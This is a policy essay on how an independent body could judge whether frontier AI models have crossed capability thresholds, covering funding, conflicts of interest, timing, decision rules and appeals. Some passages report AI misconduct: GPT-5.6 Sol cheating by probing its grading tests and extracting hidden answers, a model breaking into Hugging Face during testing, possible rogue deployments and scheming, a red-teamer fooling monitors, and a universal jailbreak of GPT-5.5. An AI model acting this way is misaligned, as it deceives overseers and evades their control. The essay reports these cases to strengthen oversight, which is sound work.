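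Philanthropy pays for most of METR's work. METR refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies, although the short version of this rule on its website doesn't mention outside investors in those companies. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million for METR from one funding initiative. That was more than all the contributions METR reported for the year, presumably because the donors were paying in instalments. If a body that decides whether thresholds have been crossed depended so heavily on one source, it would have to worry about what that source thought of its findings.

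Donors can also damage a body's reputation without interfering in its work. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that some of METR's main funders have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has criticised METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic. These links don't show that METR's findings are wrong, but a company that received an unfavourable determination would cite them.

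Government money makes evaluators less dependent on donors and developers. METR receives funding from the UK institute and a small part of its income from the EU contract. But a government that wants its national AI companies to grow may dislike a finding against one of them, so a multi-year grant is safer than one that must be renewed every year.

An industry levy would work like the charge on banks that helps to fund the Bank of England. The law would set each developer's share, perhaps by revenue or by the computing power it uses for training. A body with 200 staff paid an average of $400,000 would need $80 million a year for salaries, which is small compared with what the developers have raised. But the levy would depend on very few companies. One of them might provide half the money, so the body would need reserves in case that company went bankrupt or moved abroad.

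Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pool money for evaluators, and Anthropic says long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. A pooled fund could start before any law passes. But if membership is voluntary, an unhappy developer can leave, so the fund protects evaluators only slightly better than direct fees do. Contributors would need to commit for perhaps five years, and a separate board would need to choose the evaluators. A levy is the better permanent arrangement because it doesn't depend on developers choosing to stay.

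### Former employers, future employers and shares

Even an evaluator with sound funding can have personal ties to AI companies. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before founding METR, and El Destape reports that METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR has disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts AI company staff, and that some people on one assessment had close personal relationships with AI company staff. The prospect of a future job can also create a tie. Anthropic made a job offer to a member of the METR team that was assessing it.

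Shares are a more direct conflict because a determination can change their value. If a finding delays a model and takes 5% off the developer's value, a former employee with $1 million in shares loses $50,000. Selling the shares would remove this conflict, but a private company can restrict when former employees sell. Until they sell, they should stay out of decisions about that company and probably about its competitors too, since a finding that hurts a competitor may raise the value of their shares.

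A firm can have a conflict of interest even when none of its individual evaluators does. NPR reports that Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to companies, and that the press releases about the embedded evaluators didn't address this. A harsh report could put that work at risk. In 2002, after Enron collapsed, the United States responded to a similar problem by banning audit firms from selling most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. An AI deciding body should apply the same rule to any firm it hires.

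For individuals, US federal ethics rules are a starting point. Officials normally stay out of matters involving an employer they left within the past year, unless their agency authorises them to take part. Two years would be safer for AI, because someone who left a developer 13 months ago may have helped design the model or the tests now under review.

A cooling-off period should also apply when people leave the deciding body, or they may go easy on a company they hope to join. Six months to a year would cover the decisions that matter most to the new employer. The body would have to pay each person while they waited, which would cost about $250,000 for six months at METR's top salary. That is affordable for a few decision-makers but hard to justify for every tester.

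Disclosing a conflict of interest is cheaper than removing it. Several evaluation organisations have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard that includes questions about test conditions and conflicts of interest. METR promises to disclose any conflict it can't remove. In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter urging developers to use evaluators who disclose and reduce their conflicts and keep full editorial control. But disclosure leaves the conflicted person in place, and readers have to guess how much to discount the result. Disclosure works reasonably well for a tester whose results others can repeat, but badly for someone who votes on whether a threshold has been crossed.

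### Would strict rules exclude everyone?

Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard and has worked on AI evaluation for the UK government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have probably had some contact with the developers. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, counts only a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. Under its conflict policy, METR weighs the skills it needs against the risk of bias. A rule against any past connection could leave a deciding body with nobody who understands the evidence.

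Independent experts are easier to find for some thresholds than for others. For biological thresholds, universities and public health agencies employ virologists and statisticians who have never worked for an AI company. Cybersecurity is harder, since many specialists work for firms that might sell services to developers. Independent experts are hardest to find for a threshold about the speed of AI research, because almost everyone with first-hand knowledge of how a leading developer works has worked for one, and even METR needed help from Anthropic's researchers.

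The US Food and Drug Administration faces the same difficulty with its outside advisers on medicines. It can let someone with a financial conflict sit on an advisory committee if the need for their expertise outweighs the conflict, and it publishes the waiver. An AI deciding body could bar conflicted experts from voting but let them advise more freely than the FDA does. They could run tests, explain the results and answer questions in front of the panel, then leave before it deliberates. The full rules on shares, former employers and later jobs would then apply to perhaps nine voting members, and the body could recruit most of them from universities, public laboratories and other regulators.

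## Deciding before the next model arrives

METR's second assessment at Anthropic took 78 days, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Few models stay in the lead that long. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the top model on the research organisation Epoch AI's Capabilities Index held first place for a median of about seven weeks. If an assessment as long as METR's had begun the day a model took the lead, and that model had led for the median time, another would have overtaken it about four weeks before the assessment ended.

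A finding about a model is still useful after a newer one overtakes it, because the older model is no less dangerous than before. But the finding leaves open whether any of the model's successors has crossed the threshold. The Indian Express reports that training ended in July for Anthropic's Model 2, in August–September for Model 3 and in September–October for Model 4. On those dates, Anthropic very probably finished training Models 3 and 4 while METR was there. This suited METR, which was measuring the company's pace and gained data from each new model. A body judging one particular model would have had to choose between finishing its decision and starting again on a newer model.

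The 78 days also exclude preparation. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said in the statement carried by ETV Bharat that the company had started the process with METR "earlier in the year". A permanent body could save some of this time by arranging contracts and computer access in advance. It could also use AI to analyse data, as METR did, although interviews and arguments over redactions probably wouldn't go much faster. The time available may also shrink. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that if each model helps to build the next one sooner, each generation leaves less time to check a model before it starts helping to build its successor.

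### Release comes too late for some thresholds

The day a developer releases a model is a fairly good deadline for determining whether it has crossed a threshold about helping novices make biological weapons, because most novices can't use the model before then. It is a poor deadline when the danger comes from the developer's own use. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR noted that a model could automate AI research, or copy itself and escape control, before the public had access to it. In early 2026, METR studied four developers and concluded that AI agents already at work inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

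Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, so a deadline tied to release would never have arrived. For thresholds about research or loss of control, the body should decide before the developer lets its staff use the model widely. Some precautions are needed even earlier, because testing is itself internal use. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test. Developers therefore need to contain a powerful new model before anyone evaluates it.

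Apollo Research wants outsiders to review training runs as well as the models they produce. Its main concern is scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from the people overseeing it. A finished model that schemes might behave perfectly in every test, so a tester who sees only that version could clear it. Training records might show when a suspicious behavior appeared, and whether the developer removed it or taught the model to conceal it.

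Apollo concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders could learn, but argues that detecting scheming takes skills that building models doesn't, and that developers have little commercial reason to acquire them. One outside team could develop those skills and use them at several companies, but only if such reviews become normal practice. This argument is a good one when a threshold depends on a model's aims. It matters less for a cyber threshold, where the main question is what the model can do now, though reviewers who had followed the training would have less to read at the end.

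A check at release is still needed, because a model's safeguards may not be final until then. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that experts at the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration before release.

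A release check can be much shorter than a full assessment if the body has already judged the model's abilities. The body still has to confirm that the developer is releasing the same model, with the tools the body tested, and that the safeguards work on the version customers will get.

### When the tests run out

A body that starts early can still find that its tests no longer work. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains that a very good model and an extremely good one both score 100%, so a benchmark can compare models only while they get some questions right and others wrong. Models now pass through that range quickly.

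METR's time horizon, which measures a model's ability by task length, has the same limitation. METR needs tasks that the model fails to find where its ability ends, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). If the threshold had been 40 hours, about a working week, that estimate could not have shown whether the model had crossed it.

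On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's attempt to catch up with newer models. They added tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, and some open-ended tasks that computers can't mark automatically. The longer tasks partly restored METR's ability to measure the most capable models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

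Those figures have a weaker basis than the earlier ones, because METR mostly estimated how long people would need for the new tasks instead of timing people on them. Having two people attempt each of 50 week-long tasks would take 100 working weeks, and the models would improve a great deal in the meantime. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* says that in 2024 many academics were shocked by the $100,000 cost of GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and argues that each harder test costs more than the last.

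The open-ended tasks test judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers found none of the designs useful, although METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There were only a few such tasks, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

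This complicates any threshold for automating research, because research depends partly on choosing what to investigate. Results can differ widely outside a test. From its own records, OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. At a similar success rate, METR's week-long figure is more than ten times that length.

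Naam concludes from data like these in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's chart badly overstate what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is growing. His criticism of the forecasts has merit. But employees choose which tasks to give an agent, and they may choose harder ones as the agents improve, which would hold the success rate down. A deciding body should look at both kinds of evidence and decide beforehand which one its threshold refers to.

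It should also replace its tests before they become too easy for models. If the hardest tasks in a set are four times as long as those a leading model can do today, and that length doubles every 3.6 months, models would be able to do the hardest tasks in about seven months. Building the next set could easily take that long.

### Six ways to time a decision

A body can combine the following procedures. The delays are rough, and they assume that the developer cooperates.

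| Procedure | Delay | Workload | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed calendar | Up to the whole interval, plus the assessment | Steady and easy to plan | A model crosses the threshold just after a review |
| Decision for each release | Weeks added before each release | Heavy, with sudden peaks | The body rushes, or never examines internal models |
| Continuous monitoring | Days, once the data are flowing | Permanent staff at each developer | Everyone watches the figures and nobody decides |
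| One decision for a family of models | Almost none for later members | Light | A later member differs more than anyone expected |
| Early-warning level | None, if the warning comes early enough | Constant light checks, then a full assessment | The warning measure misses the important change |
| Interim finding | Days | Light at first, then a full assessment | The temporary finding never becomes a decision |

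The main advantage of a calendar is that it lets a body examine several companies at once, as METR did when it studied four developers in a single window from 16 February to 16 March 2026. But the interval between reviews matters a great deal. If the length of tasks a model can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about 1.8 times in a quarter and ten times in a year. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) explains why the International AI Safety Report, which 30 countries back, needed an update before its second annual edition. Companies can also exploit a known timetable by finishing a model the week after a review.

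Deciding at every release avoids that problem but needs far more people. thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes how OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and had GPT-6.2 versions of Astra and its Sol model out by late November. If four developers each released five models a year and each assessment took six weeks, the body would have more than two assessments under way on average. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR has limited capacity and may measure a model some time after its release or skip it altogether. A body whose approval the developer is waiting for can't delay or skip assessments the way a voluntary tester can.

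Making one decision for a whole family of models takes considerably less work than assessing each model separately. METR tried something close to this with OpenAI's models. It had judged that modest improvements on GPT-5 were very unlikely to create serious risks from automated research or rogue replication unless the trend broke dramatically. When GPT-5.1-Codex-Max arrived, METR examined whether it was one of those modest improvements and updated its forecast to cover the following six months.

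A decision covering a model family needs an expiry date like that, and a list of events that would end it sooner. The UK AI Security Institute has suggested triggers for retesting: a score above the previous best, new tools such as web search, a longer context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once), or an outside discovery that gets more capability out of existing models. Without these limits, developers would be tempted to call every new model a minor update.

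Continuous monitoring would catch changes between reviews. OpenAI already tracks how well its agents do research, and it wants the law to require developers to report such measures publicly. But an average can hide large differences between tasks. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models. For monitoring to reduce delay, the body would have to choose the measures itself and set the values at which it must open a formal assessment.

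Those values are early-warning levels, and they should be further below the threshold the longer the body and the developer need to respond. Suppose an assessment takes three months and stronger safeguards take another three. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, it would grow by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, before the safeguards were ready. For a threshold of 40 hours, the warning should therefore come at about 12 or 13 hours. Many thresholds have no such scale, and for those the experts would have to describe a weaker version of the dangerous ability to serve as the warning.

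A warning measure available early in training would leave more time to decide. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, measured before the later training that turns the model into an assistant. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the idea but points out that OpenAI's figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all the progress in that period came from later training, so a warning based on perplexity would have missed most of it. Developers also divide text into units differently, which makes their figures hard to compare.

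An interim finding is the best response to a credible warning, because safeguards can apply while the assessment continues. Developers have done this themselves. Anthropic put stronger protections on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar approach with Astra, and the WHO's Director-General took one with Ebola in 2026.

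A false alarm means a few weeks of restrictions, which usually does much less harm than leaving a dangerous model unprotected for the same period. But if the body can extend an interim finding indefinitely, it may avoid hard decisions, and developers will have good reason to complain. OpenAI took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to a determination on Astra. An outside body that already had access might do it in 30 to 45 days, and its rules would have to state whether the safeguards stay or lapse if its experts still disagree at the deadline.

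## Deciding on divided evidence: burden of proof, dissent and appeal

Even after 11 weeks of work at Anthropic, METR reported that much of the evidence the company redacted had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. A deciding body must still answer yes or no, and its answer depends partly on its decision rule, which sets how likely a crossing must be before the body declares one. If nobody writes the rule down in advance, the people deciding will each apply their own.

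### One estimate, three findings

METR's main analysis put Anthropic's progress at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the threshold were twice the earlier rate, assuming a lognormal distribution would give a rough estimate of the probability that the true rate exceeds it. In this distribution, the logarithm of the rate follows the usual bell curve, which suits ratios because doubling and halving count as equally large changes.

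1. The natural logarithms of 1.5 and 2.8 are 0.405 and 1.030, which are 0.625 apart.
2. A 95% interval on a bell curve is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so one standard deviation is 0.625 ÷ 3.92, or about 0.159.
3. The logarithm of 1.9 is 0.642 and that of 2 is 0.693. The threshold is therefore 0.051 ÷ 0.159, or 0.32 standard deviations, above the estimate. About 37% of the curve lies beyond that point.

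However, the middle of the interval on this scale is the square root of 1.5 × 2.8, or about 2.05, not 1.9. Centring the curve there puts the threshold 0.15 standard deviations below the centre and raises the chance that the rate exceeds it to about 56%. The published estimate and interval don't show which centre is better. A confidence interval also isn't strictly a probability statement about one rate, but a body that has to act needs some probability to act on.

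Three rules that sound reasonable give different findings:

| Rule | 37% chance | 56% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: crossed only if at least 95% likely | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| Even odds: crossed if more likely than not | Not crossed | Crossed |
| Precautionary: crossed unless less than 5% likely | Crossed | Crossed |

With this much uncertainty, the body could declare a crossing under the strict rule only if the estimate were at least about 2.6, and could rule out a crossing under the precautionary rule only if the estimate were below about 1.54. Between those values, the outcome depends on which rule applies. Doubling the standard deviation would widen that range to about 1.2 to 3.4. Poor data therefore protects a developer under the strict rule but hurts it under the precautionary rule, which gives the developer a reason to collect and share better data.

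METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. With the same spread around that figure, the chance of exceeding 2 is only about 1%, so the body would find the threshold not crossed under all three rules, even the precautionary one. The body would also need to choose its main method of analysis beforehand.

The rate is also only one part of Anthropic's threshold, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the rest. The policy compares the pace both with what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration. If the chance of a doubling were 37%, and the last two conditions then had chances of 90% and 80% (both invented figures), the chance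 of meeting all three would be about 27%. Each extra condition can only lower the total, but allowing the company to count a doubling that it expects raises it.

"Plausible" and "likely" are already standards of proof. The policy supplies them for the supporting conditions but has none for the doubling itself.

### Weighing the two mistakes

There is a better way to choose a rule than by how reasonable it sounds. Let p be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, M the cost of missing a real crossing and F the cost of a false alarm. If the body declares no crossing, the expected cost of a mistake is p × M. If it declares one, the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. It should declare a crossing when p × M is the larger of the two. Writing r for M ÷ F, that means declaring when:

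p > 1 ÷ (1 + r)

If a false alarm and a missed crossing are equally bad, r is 1 and the cut-off is 50%. The strict rule makes sense only if a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a missed crossing, and the precautionary rule only if a missed crossing is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. It would be odd to build a system of capability thresholds and then adopt the strict rule.

If the probability of a crossing is 37%, the body should declare one if a missed crossing would be more than about 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm. At 56%, the ratio only has to be above about 0.8. Nobody can calculate this ratio precisely for a catastrophe that has never happened, but people who put it at 5 and people who put it at 50 can agree to declare a crossing at either probability.

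The ratio also depends on what follows from the finding. Extra monitoring is a small burden, so a 5% chance that the threshold has been crossed might justify it, while a halt of several months might need a 50% chance. A body that used one cut-off for every consequence would order halts too readily or monitoring too rarely.

Testers have no special qualification for setting r, because r depends on how much harm a society will accept and who bears it. GovAI's *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* argues that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate actors to decide how much risk is too much. The same reasoning applies to the cut-off. A legislature or regulator could set it for each kind of safeguard, as the British government sets the inflation target, and leave the deciding body to estimate the probability.

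### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

A carefully chosen cut-off gives no protection if someone else can choose how to count the results. In its June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out the tests used to mark it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

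METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it also calculated Sol's time horizon in two other ways. The last column below compares the results with an invented threshold of 40 hours.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon (95% interval) | Finding at 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | Not crossed under any of the three rules |
| Discard | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | Crossed under the even-odds and precautionary rules |
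| Count as success | Over 270 hours, beyond METR's reliable range | Far above the threshold, with no published interval |

Counting cheating as failure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The best way to score cheating depends on the threshold. For an automated research threshold, it should count as failure, because a model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the research. For a cyber threshold, the theft itself could be evidence of ability.

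METR considered none of the three figures robust, but still concluded from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Relying on that evidence was reasonable because METR thought Sol was well short of the threshold, but it wouldn't be reasonable for a model close to the threshold. Before testing starts, the deciding body should choose the scoring rule and settle the wording of the task instructions, which METR believes can affect how often a model cheats. It should also publish the results under the main alternative scoring rules, as METR did.

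### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inadequate. In its May review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) found the company's evidence too weak to support a conclusion that METR itself accepted on other grounds. If Anthropic had carried the burden and nobody else had tested the model, the company would have lost until it produced better evidence. Its flawed survey would have been enough if outsiders had carried the burden of disproving its conclusion.

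Once a model passes an early-warning level, its developer should carry the burden of proof, because the developer holds most of the evidence and could otherwise gain by withholding it. If a developer refuses to show the body relevant data, the body should be free to assume the data are unfavourable. Below the warning level, it would be fairer to require the body to give a reason before demanding a full case.

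Nobody can prove beyond doubt that a model lacks an ability, so the developer needs to know what evidence would be enough. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from an association of leading developers, concludes that a single evaluation is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a biological threshold. It recommends combining tests of several obstacles to making and releasing a biological weapon, including acquiring materials and troubleshooting the design. But it says that the field doesn't yet know which combination of evidence is sufficient, and that developers must judge for themselves what counts as "significant" help. A deciding body could publish a provisional list of the evidence it would treat as sufficient and revise it only between cases.

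### One decider or a panel

One official can act within hours and is clearly responsible for the decision. A panel is slower but harder to pressure, and it can catch mistakes. If nine members each had an independent 70% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. But panel members who all rely on one developer's data would share any errors in it, so the gain would be smaller.

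Each member should estimate the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, and the chair should apply the cut-off to the median. Asking members for a yes or no is a mistake when the cut-off isn't 50%. Suppose the cut-off is 25%, five members think there is a 40% chance of a crossing, and four think there is a 10% chance. All nine would probably vote no, even though the median estimate of 40% means that the body should declare a crossing. This could easily have happened with Anthropic's July models, since most of the relevant researchers at both Anthropic and METR leaned towards "not crossed", according to Zinner. Using probabilities would also give the WHO's split committees something more useful to report than a lack of consensus.

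The rules also need to specify which action requires agreement. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, describes the February 2026 policy as giving two executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust veto points over big advances in capability. A veto makes a system more cautious if it applies to going ahead, but less cautious if it applies to declaring that a threshold has been crossed.

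Only the cut-off should be set cautiously. If testers inflate doubtful scores to be safe, panel members then inflate their estimates, and the body applies a low cut-off, the result will be much more cautious than anyone intended.

### Publishing disagreement

A dissent is most useful when it identifies the assumption behind the disagreement. A panel member who thought METR's estimate too high could point to the choice of baseline. One who thought it too low could argue that automating more research tasks may speed things up further, as METR itself warned, according to Infobae. Each could say what evidence would change their mind. METR described its internal disagreements collectively, so readers can't tell how many people dissented or why.

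Outside evaluators now have somewhat better terms for disagreeing with developers. METR had only an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the GPT-5.6 Sol report for confidential material without changing its conclusions. OpenAI retained the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reproduces the terms for Apollo Research. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

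Interviews remain a weak point because Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may, however, say when OpenAI has declined to attest. A public deciding body should go further and let dissenting members publish their reasons without the developer's consent. Any secret evidence should go in an annex that a second panel with clearance can read.

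### When two evaluators disagree

Two evaluators may reach different findings because they measure a model against different baselines. In the versions that the Frontier Model Forum compared in May 2025, OpenAI measured the help a model gives against the tools available in 2021, Anthropic against online resources from 2023, and Amazon against what was publicly available at the time. As publicly available tools improve, a model may seem to add less to them even while its absolute abilities grow.

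Apparent agreement also needs checking, to see whether both conclusions concern the same threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) concludes that Sol did not reach High in AI self-improvement. METR publicly concluded that it did not reach Critical, a higher level. METR's finding only partly supports OpenAI's, because a model could reach High without reaching Critical.

Before voting, the deciding body should have both evaluators sign a short statement of what they agree on, where they differ and which test could settle the disagreement. The evaluators should then run that test on the same version of the model. If only one evaluator gets the model to complete a dangerous task, and can repeat the success, the body should not average that result with the other evaluator's failure.

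Averaging makes more sense for estimates of a rate. If one evaluator put the chance that the rate exceeds 2 at 37% and another put it at 1%, and the body trusted them equally, the combined chance would be 19%. The body should declare a crossing if missing one would do more than about four times as much harm as a false alarm. If the evaluators still disagree at the deadline, temporary safeguards should stay in place while the panel votes, but only for a fixed period, perhaps two weeks. Otherwise either side could benefit from prolonging the dispute.

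### Appealing against a finding

Developers will want to appeal when the body finds that a model has crossed a threshold, but hardly anyone has both the motive and the right to appeal when it finds that a model has not. Over time, the body would learn that it gets into trouble only for wrongly finding that a model has crossed a threshold. The right to appeal should therefore extend to dissenting panel members, government AI institutes and any evaluator that worked on the case.

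An appeal panel shouldn't repeat the whole assessment. US courts reviewing a federal agency's technical findings usually ask whether the agency considered the relevant evidence and gave adequate reasons, and defer to the agency on much of the science. That is a good model for most AI appeals. New evidence should go back to the original body, which already has the access and expertise to test it.

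Safeguards should normally remain in force during the appeal. A leading model may hold first place for only about seven weeks, so suspending safeguards for two months could outlast the period when the decision mattered most. In return, the developer is entitled to a quick decision. Allowing 14 days to file and 30 days to decide would be demanding but possible if the appeal judges already had security clearance.

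### Correcting a mistake

If the body wrongly finds that a model has crossed a threshold, it can fairly easily reverse the finding and lift the safeguards, although the developer can't recover the lost time. Failing to detect a real crossing can be much harder to undo, because a developer can restrict a model that runs on its own servers but can't recall one whose weights are public.

The deciding body may also discover its mistake long afterwards. Anthropic warned prospective shareholders on 26 October 2026 that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. By Zinner's account, it added a week later that this had already occurred. The body should be able to correct the record for an earlier date, even if a newer model has made the old finding less urgent, because the correction might show that other decisions relied on the same faulty test.

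A correction also needs as much publicity as the original determination. Zinner found no separate announcement of Anthropic's November determination in its newsroom or on its policy page. The filing doesn't identify the future models behind the determination or say when the company expects them to cause the acceleration. These omissions make the finding hard to challenge now and almost as hard to check later. A body that bases a determination on a forecast should state which result, by which date, would cause it to withdraw the determination.

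Small changes in an estimate shouldn't repeatedly switch safeguards on and off. For example, the body could declare a crossing when the estimated probability reaches 25% and lift the finding only when the estimate falls below 10%.

### Objections to a precautionary rule

The most obvious objection is lost time. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In an essay quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead.

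A false alarm can therefore be expensive, which affects how large r should be but doesn't justify demanding near-certainty. It also costs less if the early safeguards would be useful anyway. Anthropic's plans for when it reaches its research threshold include recording critical development activity and watching for threats from insiders, including AI systems. Most of that work would still be valuable if the company turned out to be below the threshold.

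Frequent false alarms could also lead governments and developers to treat declarations as routine. If a body declared a crossing in 100 cases, each with a 37% probability, it would be wrong in about 63. Publishing the probability with each finding would help, as would calling low-probability findings warnings and reserving "crossed" for stronger evidence. Some fatigue would probably remain, and the body should count it among the harms of a false alarm.

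The objection about rivals is harder to answer. If only careful developers follow a precautionary rule, business moves to the others. Applying the rule to every large developer in a country solves this within that country, but Amodei estimates that Chinese models are rarely more than six to 12 months behind, and a national body has no authority over them. The harm from delaying domestic developers belongs in F as well. Its size depends on whether the rival has similar safeguards and how much of the lead the finding uses up, so a two-week restriction on internal use is much easier to defend than an open-ended halt.

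Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects to this kind of regulation for other reasons. In remarks quoted by Freedom Bunker, he says that Amodei has no plan for keeping the officials in check, and that incumbents who can afford armies of lawyers will end up writing the rules. Publishing reasons and dissents and allowing appeals would partly address the first complaint. The second is a problem if developers carry the burden of proof, because a small company may struggle to assemble the evidence even when its model is harmless. The body could reduce the incumbents' advantage by running the standard tests itself and charging large developers for them.

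## Independent evaluation organisations as the deciding body

Several evaluation organisations already do much of the work needed to determine whether a threshold has been crossed. They have tested unreleased models, read confidential company reports and worked inside developers' offices, all without new legislation. So far they have acted as testers and advisers, and making one of them the deciding body would give it a decision that its contracts leave to the developer.

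### What each organisation assesses

METR's evaluations have the broadest scope. In its study of four developers in early 2026, METR examined whether the AI agents working inside each company had the means to cause harm, a motive to try and an opportunity to succeed despite the safeguards. To test the safeguards, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a rogue AI. METR reports that the researcher disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. Current models would find this much harder, because monitors with access to the researcher's notes as well would have caught the plan almost immediately. A capability threshold mostly concerns means, so determining whether one has been crossed would use only part of this work.

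Apollo Research tests whether models work against the people in charge of them. Its July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol covered strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. Transluce, a research nonprofit, is examining OpenAI's alignment tests to see what they miss, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The company Goodfire studies how models work internally. SecureBio reviews claims about biological and chemical weapons.

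None of these organisations could apply every threshold. METR is the obvious choice for automated AI research and SecureBio for biology, but no organisation on the list specialises in cybersecurity, the field in which OpenAI has found models to be Critical. A developer would therefore need a different evaluator for each kind of threshold, or a consortium with an agreed rule for which member decides.

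### Checking the reasoning and repeating the tests

Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) divides outside assessments into three kinds, which it calls confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

In confirmation, outsiders check the developer's own work. They may rerun its tests, review whether those tests measure the right thing, or check whether the results support the conclusion. Examples include METR's May 2026 critique of Anthropic's staff survey and an earlier review by METR (2025) of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. For the earlier review, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft critique by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team. A deciding body should always ask for the internal critic's draft, since it is an easy way to find out where the company thinks its case is weakest.

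In a robustness assessment, outsiders use their own methods to examine the same safety claim. METR (2026) did this with Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release in September. Over 10 business days, METR gave the model five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on a limited budget.

Supplementation means lending the developer expertise or staff it lacks, often to design new tests in a specialised field. It can produce good evidence, but the outside organisation is working for the developer. Goodfire's agreement with OpenAI is close to this arrangement, because OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings.

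The Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough when a model is far from a threshold, and that a model near one might also need a robustness assessment. This is sensible, because repeating a flawed test doesn't fix its flaws. If METR had given Anthropic's survey to the same 16 people again, the answers would probably have been just as uninformative.

A robustness assessment comes closest to what a deciding body needs, but METR wrote that its work on Opus 5.5 "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold". Anthropic could also edit the summary before METR approved it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) similarly describes outside assessments as a way to confirm OpenAI's claims or add evidence to them, so OpenAI still decides whether a threshold has been crossed.

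UK AISI, itself an evaluator, considers the science too immature for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. A finding that a model has not crossed a threshold is much like such a certificate, and developers would usually want that finding.

### From a pledge to signed agreements

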